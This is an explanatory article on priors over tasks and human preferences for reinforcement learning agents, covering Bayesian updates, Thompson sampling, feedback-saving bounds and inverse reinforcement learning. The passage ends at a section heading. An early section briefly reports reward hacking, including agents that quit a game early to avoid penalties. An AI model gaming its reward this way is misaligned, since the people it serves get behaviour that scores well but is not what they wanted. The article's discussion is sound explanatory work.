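# Priors over tasks and preferences for reinforcement learning agents

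## What is a prior over tasks or preferences, and why would an agent need one?

A prior over tasks is a probability distribution over the reward functions that a reinforcement learning agent might have to optimize, set before the agent has had any feedback on the task at hand. When the reward functions represent what a particular person might want, it is also a prior over preferences. The idea combines reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, with Bayesian statistics, in which probabilities are revised as evidence comes in. This combination is most useful when evidence about the goal is hard to get, as evidence about people's wishes usually is.

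### Agents, policies and reward functions

An agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that acts in an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the state changes, partly by chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and the agent tries to find a policy that makes the total of these numbers large over time.

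The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The state includes the customer's age and the contents of the shopping cart, the action is the product the shop suggests next, and the reward is the profit at checkout. The reward function is easy to specify here because the shop already records its profits.

Household work is harder to score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. This failure is called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents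 that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

A task here means one reward function in a given environment. Tidying a room for an owner who worries about the glassware is a different task from tidying it for an owner with guests at the door, even if the robot is the same.

### Why feedback from people is sparse

If nobody can write down the reward function, people can judge the agent's behaviour instead. The most direct method is for a person to watch the agent and assign the rewards. Christiano and colleagues rejected this because reinforcement learning with large neural networks needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and someone would have had to watch all of it. They asked people to judge only a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements.

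Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted in a simulated environment and adjusted its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicted. The system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour for which several versions of the reward model gave conflicting predictions. A person marked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The software refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

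On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward function. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game; in Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level on human feedback. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so an experiment required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, an estimated reduction in human feedback of roughly three orders of magnitude. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

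Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing, and concluded that further savings in feedback would bring diminishing returns. That holds for two-second clips of video games, but long written answers take longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to compare one pair, on queries chosen to be difficult. At that pace, 5,500 comparisons would take about 640 hours. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000.

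Language models can compare answers in place of people. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project spent on crowdworkers, and that a synthetic one costs one to two cents. For the same money, synthetic data matched or beat human data in every test they ran, although the final scores also came from a language model. But a synthetic label records which answer the judging model ranks higher. A household robot serves one owner, whose preferences may differ from the model's and who will not sit through thousands of comparisons.

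Feedback is also sparse when it comes only at the end of a task. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (2023) describes learning from such a signal as a major challenge for standard methods, and adds that real-world agents rarely have to start from nothing. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information per attempt, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that this limit holds even if a language model produces a million tokens (word fragments) before receiving the score. The score carries a full bit only if the agent succeeds half the time. At a success rate of one in a hundred, the average is about 0.08 bits. The essay grants that partial credit would raise the limit, and that one bit about success can be worth more than many bits about the wording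 of a web page. Still, if an owner only says "no" after an hour of tidying, the agent can't tell from that answer which of its several hundred movements was the mistake.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 started each task with an untrained policy. The researchers also removed the signals that mark the end of a game, because these revealed something about the goal, so human feedback was the only guidance left. By contrast, a person who comes to tidy a stranger's house already assumes that the owner doesn't want any glasses broken, and asks about preferences that are less obvious.

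A prior puts assumptions of this kind into numbers. Suppose the agent has a list of possible reward functions. The prior P(r) is the probability it gives to reward function r before any feedback, and an uninformed prior spreads that probability broadly, with no favourite. The likelihood P(d | r) is the assumed probability that a person with reward function r would give the feedback d. Once d arrives, Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

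P(r | d) = P(d | r) × P(r) / Σ P(d | r′) × P(r′)

The denominator sums over every reward function r′ on the list and serves only to make the posterior probabilities add up to one. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of feedback. With a continuous range of reward functions, the sum becomes an integral, which is generally difficult to compute, and much of the technical work in the field goes into approximating it.

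For preference comparisons the usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward that r gives to behaviour A. Then

P(A preferred to B | r) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The probability depends only on the lead, R(A) − R(B). A lead of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues used this formula to fit their reward model, but they also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Their method therefore had an explicit likelihood but no explicit prior over tasks, and it looked for a reward model that fitted the comparisons well instead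 of keeping a probability for every candidate.

### The tidying robot

Suppose a robot that tidies a living room has two candidate reward functions for its owner, one that rewards care and one that rewards speed. The robot shows the owner two clips. In the first, it carries the glasses to the kitchen one at a time. In the second, it sweeps them all onto a tray and finishes in half the time. The owner prefers the first.

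Suppose an owner who values care would choose the careful clip with probability 0.8, and an owner who values speed would choose it with probability 0.2. (In the Bradley–Terry model, 0.8 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4.) Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products. The table shows this calculation for three priors.

| Prior for care | Care: prior × 0.8 | Speed: prior × 0.2 | Posterior for care |
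|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The evidence is the same in every row and multiplies the odds on care by four, so differences in the robot's final belief come from its prior. With a prior of 0.1, the robot still considers speed more likely after its owner has chosen care, and it needs a second answer of the same kind before it considers care more likely.

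If a robot correctly starts with a 0.1 probability that a household values care over speed, it should still think the household probably values speed after seeing it choose the careful clip once. Suppose that ten of a hundred households value care and ninety value speed. Eight of the ten would choose the careful clip, and so would eighteen of the ninety. Only eight of those twenty-six households value care, which is 31%. A prior of 0.1 does harm when it does not match the households that the robot actually meets.

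### Acting before the answer is in

The robot has to tidy while it is still unsure. The simplest model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. She can pull the arm that has paid best so far or try another that might be better. Regret measures her performance as the total reward she loses compared with pulling the best arm every time.

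Always choosing the arm with the highest estimated payout can leave the gambler stuck on a bad one. Suppose three arms pay out with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the gambler starts with a uniform prior, under which every arm has an expected payout of 0.5. If she tries the worst arm first and it pays out on the first two pulls, its estimate will rise above 0.5 and probably stay there, so she may never try the other two.

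Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates the posterior on the result. Russo and colleagues give an example in which two arms have had a thousand trials each, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, while a third has had only a handful, with an estimated rate of 0.4. Thompson sampling picks the 0.6 arm about 82% of the time, the well-tested 0.4 arm practically never, and the little-tested arm about 18% of the time. These percentages match the posterior probability that each arm is the best, so the agent explores only where it might gain something.

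Thompson sampling takes a prior as input, which lets a designer build in knowledge of the domain. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) describes this as an important benefit. The usual prior for payout probabilities is a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of earlier successes and failures. A designer who is fairly confident that an arm pays out often can start it at nine successes and one failure, as if someone had already pulled it ten times. Experiments are needed to measure how many real trials a good prior saves.

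The tidying robot can use the same procedure. With a posterior probability of 0.31 that the owner values care, it would work carefully on about three days in ten and quickly on the rest. If the owner does value care, each quick day adds to the regret and may lead to broken glass, so safety during learning is a separate problem.

### Priors over rewards, over the world and over policies

Researchers also use "prior" for probabilities over things other than tasks and preferences. In most model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a model of its environment, the prior covers how the world works, and the designer treats the reward function as known. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that this is because the dynamics are hard to model in advance in many domains, while domain knowledge determines the reward. In their online shop example, such a prior might encode the assumption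 that a customer with one product of a brand in the cart is likely to prefer more of the same brand.

Preference learning drops the assumption that the reward is known. For the tidying robot, a prior over the world covers the chance that a glass breaks when it falls, and a prior over rewards covers how much the owner minds. The robot needs different evidence for each, because it could watch a thousand glasses fall and learn the breakage rate to within a few percent without learning anything about what its owner cares about.

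A prior over policies concerns behaviour directly. *Parrot* (2020) learns a mapping from random numbers to actions that are likely to be useful, so an agent facing a new task makes sensible movements even when it acts at random. The mapping is invertible, so the agent can still take any action it needs. *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) keeps a new policy close to a "prior policy" fitted to recorded behaviour. This discourages untested actions but can also make it harder for the agent to improve on the recorded behaviour, so the method includes a second version of the prior that favours recorded actions that were good for the current task. Such a prior might help a robot grip a cup properly for either owner, but it doesn't represent the probability that a particular owner prefers care. If the recordings came from people in a hurry, the robot will also rush, even though nobody stated a preference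 for speed.

Some papers use "prior" more loosely. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which presents a robotics method, the "prior reward" is a single initial guess at the reward function, and human comparisons are then used to train a correction to it. The guess serves the same purpose as a prior over rewards, but it is not a probability distribution.

### Starting weights as an implicit prior

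The starting weights of a neural network act as an implicit prior. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, usually in many small steps, so a network reaches solutions near its starting point more easily than distant ones. Designers commonly draw the first weights at random, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) interprets the distribution they draw from as a Bayesian prior over the network's parameters. Another method, MAML, uses many training tasks to find starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed that one can treat MAML as approximate inference in a Bayesian model whose tasks share parameters.

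In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that a set of starting weights is not a prior, because it is a single hypothesis rather than a distribution over hypotheses, and because it is not part of the quantity that later training minimises. A defender can answer that brief training keeps the network near its starting point, which amounts to a preference for nearby solutions. Tarshish and colleagues reply that the theory behind this answer covers only linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and that MAML does not determine how long the training should last.

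They also tested a network that McCoy and Griffiths had trained with MAML to give it the prior of a Bayesian language learner. With longer training on a small set of strings, the network's errors on those strings fell, but its errors on new strings rose. After 1,000 training examples from a language in which every string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, the network placed the end of the string correctly only up to 38 of each letter, whereas the Bayesian learner had found the rule for any length. This was one network working on artificial languages, so it does not show that a reward model would fail in the same way. It is still a reason to be careful about calling a prior "implicit" in a network's starting weights. Those weights can bias learning towards some reward functions, but a designer cannot read a probability for care or speed from them, and the bias may not last through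 long training.

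## How much feedback can a prior save?

A prior can save feedback by reducing what the agent still has to learn and by helping it pick questions whose answers will teach it more. Information theory measures both savings in bits.

### Counting what is left to learn

The entropy of a prior is the agent's uncertainty about the reward function, expressed as a number of bits:

H = −Σ P(r) × log₂ P(r)

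The sum runs over every candidate reward function r. The entropy is zero if one candidate has all the probability, and it is highest, at log₂ N, if N candidates are equally likely. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose the tidying robot has 1,024 candidates instead of two, one for every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions about how the owner likes the house kept. A uniform prior over them has an entropy of 10 bits, and an owner who never made a mistake could identify the right candidate in ten answers, each halving the list. Suppose instead that the prior puts half its weight on one candidate and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,023. The favourite contributes 0.5 bits to the entropy and the others contribute about 5.5 in total, so the robot has about 6 bits left to learn.

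Owners make mistakes. If an answer is right 90% of the time, the errors have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the answer can carry at most the remaining 0.53 bits. Dividing 10 and 6 by 0.53 gives minimums of about 19 and 11 questions. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

| Chance that an answer is right | Most bits per answer | Floor with the uniform prior | Floor with the informed prior |
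|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 | 11 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 36 | 22 |

A real robot would need more questions than this. An answer provides a full bit only if the question splits the remaining probability evenly, and noisy answers never bring complete certainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026) say in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that reward models tend to need thousands of comparisons because each answer provides at most one bit.

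The figure of 11 questions is also an average over owners. If the favourite is the owner's true reward function, the robot needs only 1 bit, or about two questions. If the true reward function is one of the others, the robot needs 11 bits, or about 21 questions, two more than with the uniform prior. The prior saves feedback on average because the favourite is correct for half of all owners. If it were correct for fewer, the saving would shrink and could become a loss.

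### From bits to regret

These floors apply to a robot that only asks questions. A robot that has to tidy while it learns also pays in regret, and Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how that cost depends on the prior. They distinguish "hard knowledge", which fixes the family of possibilities, from "soft knowledge", which makes some members of the family more likely than others. Nearly all earlier guarantees on regret depended on hard knowledge alone, so they gave a designer no idea of what a better prior would buy. Russo and Van Roy proved that for Thompson sampling

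expected regret ≤ √(Γ × H(A\*) × T)

where T is the number of rounds, A\* is the action that is in fact best, H(A\*) is the prior's entropy about which action that is, and Γ is a ceiling on a quantity they call the information ratio. The formula assumes that rewards vary by no more than 1, and it measures entropy with natural logarithms, so that one bit counts as 0.69.

Regret grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per round shrinks over time. The entropy term, H(A\*), measures uncertainty only about the best action. If two owners have different reward functions but the same favorite way of tidying, the robot never has to find out which of them it works for. H(A\*) is therefore never larger than the entropy of the reward function and may be much smaller.

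The information ratio is the square of the agent's expected regret in a round, divided by the information it expects to gain in that round about which action is best. When the ratio is low, the agent expects large regret only in rounds where it also expects to learn a lot. Russo and Van Roy showed that for Thompson sampling the ratio is at most half the number of actions, even if the agent learns nothing about the other actions from trying one. If the average reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the ratio is at most d/2, because the agent then learns something from each trial about every action that shares those features.

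The proof starts from the definition of the information ratio, by which the regret in each round equals the square root of the product of the ratio and the information gained. Over all the rounds, the agent can gain at most the information it lacked at the start, H(A\*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the T square roots is greatest when the agent gains the same amount of information in each round, and that greatest value is the bound.

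Suppose the robot can choose among 1,024 ways of tidying, each best for one candidate reward function, and that reward depends on ten known features. Over 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is 186 with the uniform prior, which has 10 bits of entropy, and 144 with the informed prior, which has 6. The bound is only about 23% lower because it grows with the square root of the entropy, and the square root of 6/10 is 0.77. The number of rounds needed to guarantee an average regret below 0.1 per round is proportional to the entropy itself, so it falls by 40%, from 3,466 to 2,079.

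The ten features matter far more here. Without them, the ceiling on the information ratio rises from 5 to 512 and the bound rises from 186 to 1,884. The larger bound guarantees nothing, because the robot cannot lose more than 1,000 in 1,000 rounds.

All these figures are upper bounds on regret, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, so they assume that the prior is correct. Russo and Van Roy did not know of any general lower bounds that depend on the prior. A 23% reduction in the upper bound is therefore good evidence that a prior helps, but the actual regret could fall by more or less than that.

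The entropy term becomes useless when actions form a continuum, such as every speed at which a robot might move its arm. Entropy grows without limit as the number of equally likely actions rises, and the bound grows with it, even though Thompson sampling works well on such problems. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, solved this by considering only what the agent must learn to act almost optimally. They divided the possible reward parameters into cells small enough that mistaking one parameter for another in the same cell reduces expected reward by at most a small amount ε per round. The agent then has to learn only which cell contains the true parameter, and the bound becomes √(Γ × H(cell) × T) + εT. Larger cells reduce the first term but increase the second.

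For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, this gives a bound of roughly d√T, up to a logarithmic factor, however many actions there are. To get this formula, Dong and Van Roy replaced the entropy of the cell with the logarithm of the number of cells. That logarithm is the same for every prior, so a sharper prior lowers the general bound but not the final formula.

Feedback is harder to analyze when the owner gives only a thumbs up or down. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024) model this feedback with the S-shaped curve also used in the Bradley–Terry model. Nearly all earlier bounds grew exponentially with the steepness of the curve, which makes little sense, because a steep curve means that the owner's answers are reliable. Gouverneur and colleagues found an error in a previous attempt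 to fix this and proved a bound that grows only logarithmically with the steepness and holds for continuous actions. The general form of the bound again includes an entropy, in this case the entropy of the reward parameter rounded to a chosen precision.

### What a Gaussian prior is worth

The value of a prior is simpler to express when the unknown is a number. Suppose the robot has to learn θ, how much its owner values care on a scale from 0 to 10. The robot's prior for θ is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean m and variance t². Each rating from the owner equals θ plus random noise with variance s².

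After n ratings with average ȳ, the most probable value of θ is the one at which the pull of the prior balances the pull of the data:

(m − θ)/t² + n(ȳ − θ)/s² = 0

Multiplying through by s² and writing k for s²/t² gives

θ = (k × m + n × ȳ) / (k + n)

This is the average the robot would get if it had already seen k ratings, all equal to m, before the owner gave any. The posterior variance is s²/(k + n), again as if there had been k extra ratings. A Gaussian prior is therefore worth exactly s²/t² observations.

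If ratings scatter with a standard deviation of 2, and households differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1, the prior is worth four ratings. If the robot could predict the household with a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior would be worth sixteen. Priors are therefore most valuable when ratings are noisy and households are alike.

A prior worth k ratings supplies k/(k + n) of the estimate after n real ratings. With k = 4, that share is half after four ratings, 10% after 36 and 1% after 396. The prior saves four ratings however many are collected. That is a large saving for an owner who would give only five ratings, but hardly noticeable to a company that has bought 100,000.

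A similar rate holds for comparisons, although their noise isn't Gaussian. In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between two evenly matched options gives as much information about the difference in their rewards as a direct measurement with a noise variance of 4. When the owner would choose one option 90% of the time, the equivalent variance is about 11. A prior with a variance of 1 on that difference is therefore worth about four comparisons of the first kind or eleven of the second.

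The rule also extends to several preferences at once. Russo and Van Roy give a version of Thompson sampling in which a list of reward weights has a Gaussian prior, and the posterior remains Gaussian after every observation. Each weight can have its own variance, so a robot's prior might count for a hundred observations about broken glass, which almost everybody dislikes, and less than one about where the cushions go.

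### Asking better questions

The tidying robot can also use its prior to decide what to ask. The usual measure of a question's value is its expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the reward function. Zhou and Biyik write it as a difference:

gain = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer, if r is true)

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the person's reward function, because people are inconsistent. In the example with two kinds of owner, each of whom picks the expected clip 80% of the time, a robot that considers both kinds equally likely gains 0.28 bits from the comparison. A robot that is already 90% sure its owner values care gains only 0.10 bits and would do better to ask about something else.

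Subtracting the second term stops the agent from asking pointless questions. If two clips differ only in ways that don't change the reward under any candidate reward function, both answers are equally likely. The agent is completely unsure which answer it will get, but the two terms are equal, so the gain is zero.

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced an older criterion, *volume removal*, in 2017. The lecture slides *Learning Objectives and Preferences* explain it with a picture. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each candidate reward is a point in a space with one axis per weight. A comparison between two options corresponds to a flat surface that separates the candidates favouring one option from those favouring the other. Once the person answers, the software scales down the probability of the candidates that favour the rejected option. The agent picks the comparison whose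 less helpful answer would remove the most probability, so it looks for a surface that divides its current probability in half.

This works well if answers are reliable. With the Bradley–Terry likelihood, however, volume removal gives its highest possible score to a comparison between two identical clips. Each answer has a probability of 0.5 under every candidate, so either one "removes" half the total probability, but the candidates' relative probabilities don't change and the agent learns nothing. Information gain gives that comparison a score of zero.

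The slides also show a robot that learned to put items on shelves from the answers to ten questions. It learned the task better when the questions were chosen for information gain than when they were random. After ten random questions, it had not yet properly learned to avoid dropping things. This is only one illustration, but random questions can easily miss a preference like avoiding drops.

Choosing questions by information gain can still waste some of them if the gain is measured over the whole reward function. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that an accurate reward function is useful only as far as it helps the agent find a good policy. His method therefore chooses questions for what they reveal about which policy is best, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods in simulated driving and control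 tasks. Russo and Van Roy use the entropy of the best action for a similar reason.

### Tests on language models

All these criteria need a posterior, and computing one over the millions or billions of weights in a neural network is impractical. The usual solution is to track uncertainty about only a small part of the network. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) train the reward model normally, then fit a Gaussian posterior over only the last layer's roughly 512 weights. The posterior's width depends on how sharply the training error rises as those weights move away from their best values.

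For each prompt, the language model writes several answers, and the method picks two to compare. It draws a score for each answer from the posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and picks the answer with the highest score first. It picks the second by mixing two rules, one that favours strong answers and one that favours the answer whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. A parameter α sets the mix, from 0 for only uncertainty to 1 for only strength.

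Cercola and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with prompts from a public set of conversations. They used another reward model, PairRM, in place of a human annotator. They then measured how often the trained reward model predicted PairRM's choice on new prompts, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Comparisons used | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, best α | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
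| 1,400 | 0.561 | 0.597 (α = 0.5) | 3 |
| 3,500 | 0.549 | 0.635 (α = 1) | 1 |

Every value of α beat random pairs at both budgets, which suggests that the benefit is real, but its size is much less certain. The larger test was a single run, and random pairs scored lower there than with 1,400 comparisons, although more data should have raised their score. Asking about uncertain cases may also contribute little to the benefit. At 3,500 comparisons, picking the most uncertain rival scored 0.587, while picking strong rivals scored 0.635. Cercola and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having become accurate enough that exploration helped less.

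Both methods also started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment measured only the benefit of using a posterior to choose questions and did not compare priors. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated the reward model's accuracy with an artificial annotator, and they say the next step is to train a full policy with human raters.

Another experiment used a numerical search to compare the neural method with a Gaussian process, which has an explicit prior over whole functions. With two variables, the neural method ended with a 44% lower error on average. With ten, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural method used its full budget of 4,000. The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, which is a strong practical reason to accept rougher posteriors.

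Zhou and Biyik instead approximate the posterior by confining it to a small set of directions in which the network's weights can move. They start with a Gaussian prior centred on zero and update it after every answer. In simulated control tasks, their method learned from comparisons at least as efficiently as four other Bayesian methods and ran much faster. It is still unclear how far to trust such approximations, and the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not fully studied the quality of local approximations when the reward model is a deep network.

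The largest reported saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the results of standard training on 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons. Their annotator was also a simulation, built on a much larger model trained on real human choices. Only part of the tenfold saving can come from choosing better questions, because the new method also updates the language model continuously as answers arrive and includes a small change to the training signal that keeps performance from collapsing. The standard method collects all its comparisons before updating the model. For earlier work on active exploration, Asghari and colleagues cite savings of two to five times.

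The number of questions an agent needs to ask also depends on the options, since those a person likes almost equally are hard to rank. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives what it describes as the first guarantee for this problem that adapts to the particular set of options.

### Do values have to be low-dimensional?

If reward depends on only a few features, the agent has less to learn. The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of channels. It estimates that values with 1,000 independent dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations to learn, and values with ten would take about 200 times fewer. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

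The numbers come from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who studied a program that watches an expert and tries to perform as well. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. To come within ε of the expert's total reward with probability 1 − δ, it suffices to watch

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The post sets ε to 0.1, δ to 0.05 and, for its longer horizon of about 100 steps, γ to 0.99. With those values the formula gives 21 billion demonstrations for k = 1,000 and 120 million for k = 10, a ratio of 177. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, for several reasons.

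The theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations. The post treats this as the number a learner needs, but a proof of sufficiency cannot show that fewer would fail.

The post also wrongly describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. In the theorem, ε is an absolute amount of total reward, which can reach 100 when γ = 0.99, so ε = 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance would be ε = 10, which reduces the number of demonstrations from 21 billion to 2.1 million.

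A tighter analysis also removes most of the dependence on k. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) proved a similar guarantee without the leading factor of k, leaving only the logarithm. The absolute values of the reward weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the total reward is never larger than the error on the worst single feature. Abbeel and Ng had instead bounded the combined error over all the features. Syed and Schapire believed that the same improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table shows the effect of each correction, ignoring the small approximation errors that Syed and Schapire also allow for.

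| Sufficient number of demonstrations (γ = 0.99) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1, as in the post | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, true 10% tolerance | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire, true 10% tolerance | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

Experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than any of these figures. In a simulated grid with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng's program came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. In a driving simulator, it learned each of five driving styles from a single two-minute demonstration. When Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which of the 64 features carried any reward, the program needed even fewer demonstrations, which directly measures the feedback saved by a prior. Syed and Schapire used a weaker hint, specifying only whether each feature is good or bad. With this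 hint, their program could outperform the expert it learned from, and could produce a cautious policy without any demonstrations.

Dimension matters more if the agent learns from comparisons and has to determine every weight. Placing each weight in one of ten equal bands takes 3.3 bits. At 0.53 bits per answer, ten weights need at least 63 questions and 1,000 weights need about 6,300. The post is right that fewer dimensions make learning easier. But 6,300 comparisons is close to what Christiano and colleagues collected for one Atari game, and an agent that only needs a good policy can leave many weights uncertain.

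The post proposes its own test. If values have k dimensions, predictions of people's choices should start to improve more slowly after between k log k and k² comparisons. For k = 10, the post puts this point at about 150 comparisons, although k² is only 100. The formulas omit constant factors, so they allow 150 but don't predict it, and an experimenter could fit almost any bend in the curve to some value of k.

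The post cites evidence that language models represent approval and disapproval along very few internal directions. One commenter objected that a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The direction is useful only to a network that already knows what elephants are. Abbeel and Ng's theorem also assumes prior knowledge, since it counts only the demonstrations needed to weigh k features that the designer has already supplied. A robot that has ten suitable features for household preferences already has a very strong prior, and the theorem doesn't include the effort of finding those features.

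## How can a prior over tasks be written down by hand?

A designer with no records of earlier owners can still write a prior by choosing a formula that makes some reward functions more probable than others. Each formula assumes something about human aims, for example that only a few outcomes matter or that similar outcomes have similar value.

### A separate value for every state

The practice goes back to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which put a prior on the reward functions that might explain an expert's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function someone is pursuing from what they do, but behaviour alone rarely determines that function. In one of the paper's examples, an expert keeps returning to a state that sometimes leads, by chance, to one of two others. The expert may value that state itself, or may be hoping to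 reach one of the others.

Their likelihood resembles the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to

exp(α × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking that action and acting optimally from then on. The number α expresses the designer's confidence in the expert. At α = 0 the expert acts at random, and at a high α the expert almost never makes a mistake.

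Ramachandran and Amir usually used a prior in which each state's reward is independent of the others, and they proposed different distributions for different kinds of problem. A designer who knows nothing about the rewards can use a uniform distribution between a lowest and a highest reward. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution centred on zero fits better. The Gaussian penalises the square of each reward and the Laplace penalises its absolute value, so the choice matters when a few states have all the reward. If a total reward of 4 is either all in one state or spread evenly over four, a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes the even spread about 400 times as probable, while a Laplace prior makes the two equally probable.

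For planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggested a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the reward range. Its version puts about 20% of the probability in the lowest tenth of the range, 20% in the highest tenth and only 6% in the middle tenth. Because this distribution is symmetric, half the states are goals on average. A designer who wants goals to be rare needs to give the distribution's two parameters different values.

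Some older methods assume a prior of this kind without stating it, so a designer who uses one of them also accepts its prior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the standard algorithm of the time, published by Ng and Russell in 2000, returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the program is given the whole policy. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended this result to most of the earlier algorithms.

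A designer can also put a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator's behaviour is, instead of on the rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) do this in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* and consider such a prior more natural to specify.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the tidying robot learns that its owner likes a glass in the middle of the shelf, an independent prior gives it no reason to expect the owner to like the glass one centimetre to the left. Ramachandran and Amir dropped the assumption for a set of simulated adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. They expected states that differ in only one fact to have related rewards, since the lock hardly matters once the agent has the treasure. They expressed this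 with the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighbouring magnets line up. The resulting prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. Ramachandran and Amir had built the games from a database of common-sense knowledge, so their assumption suited the games well.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

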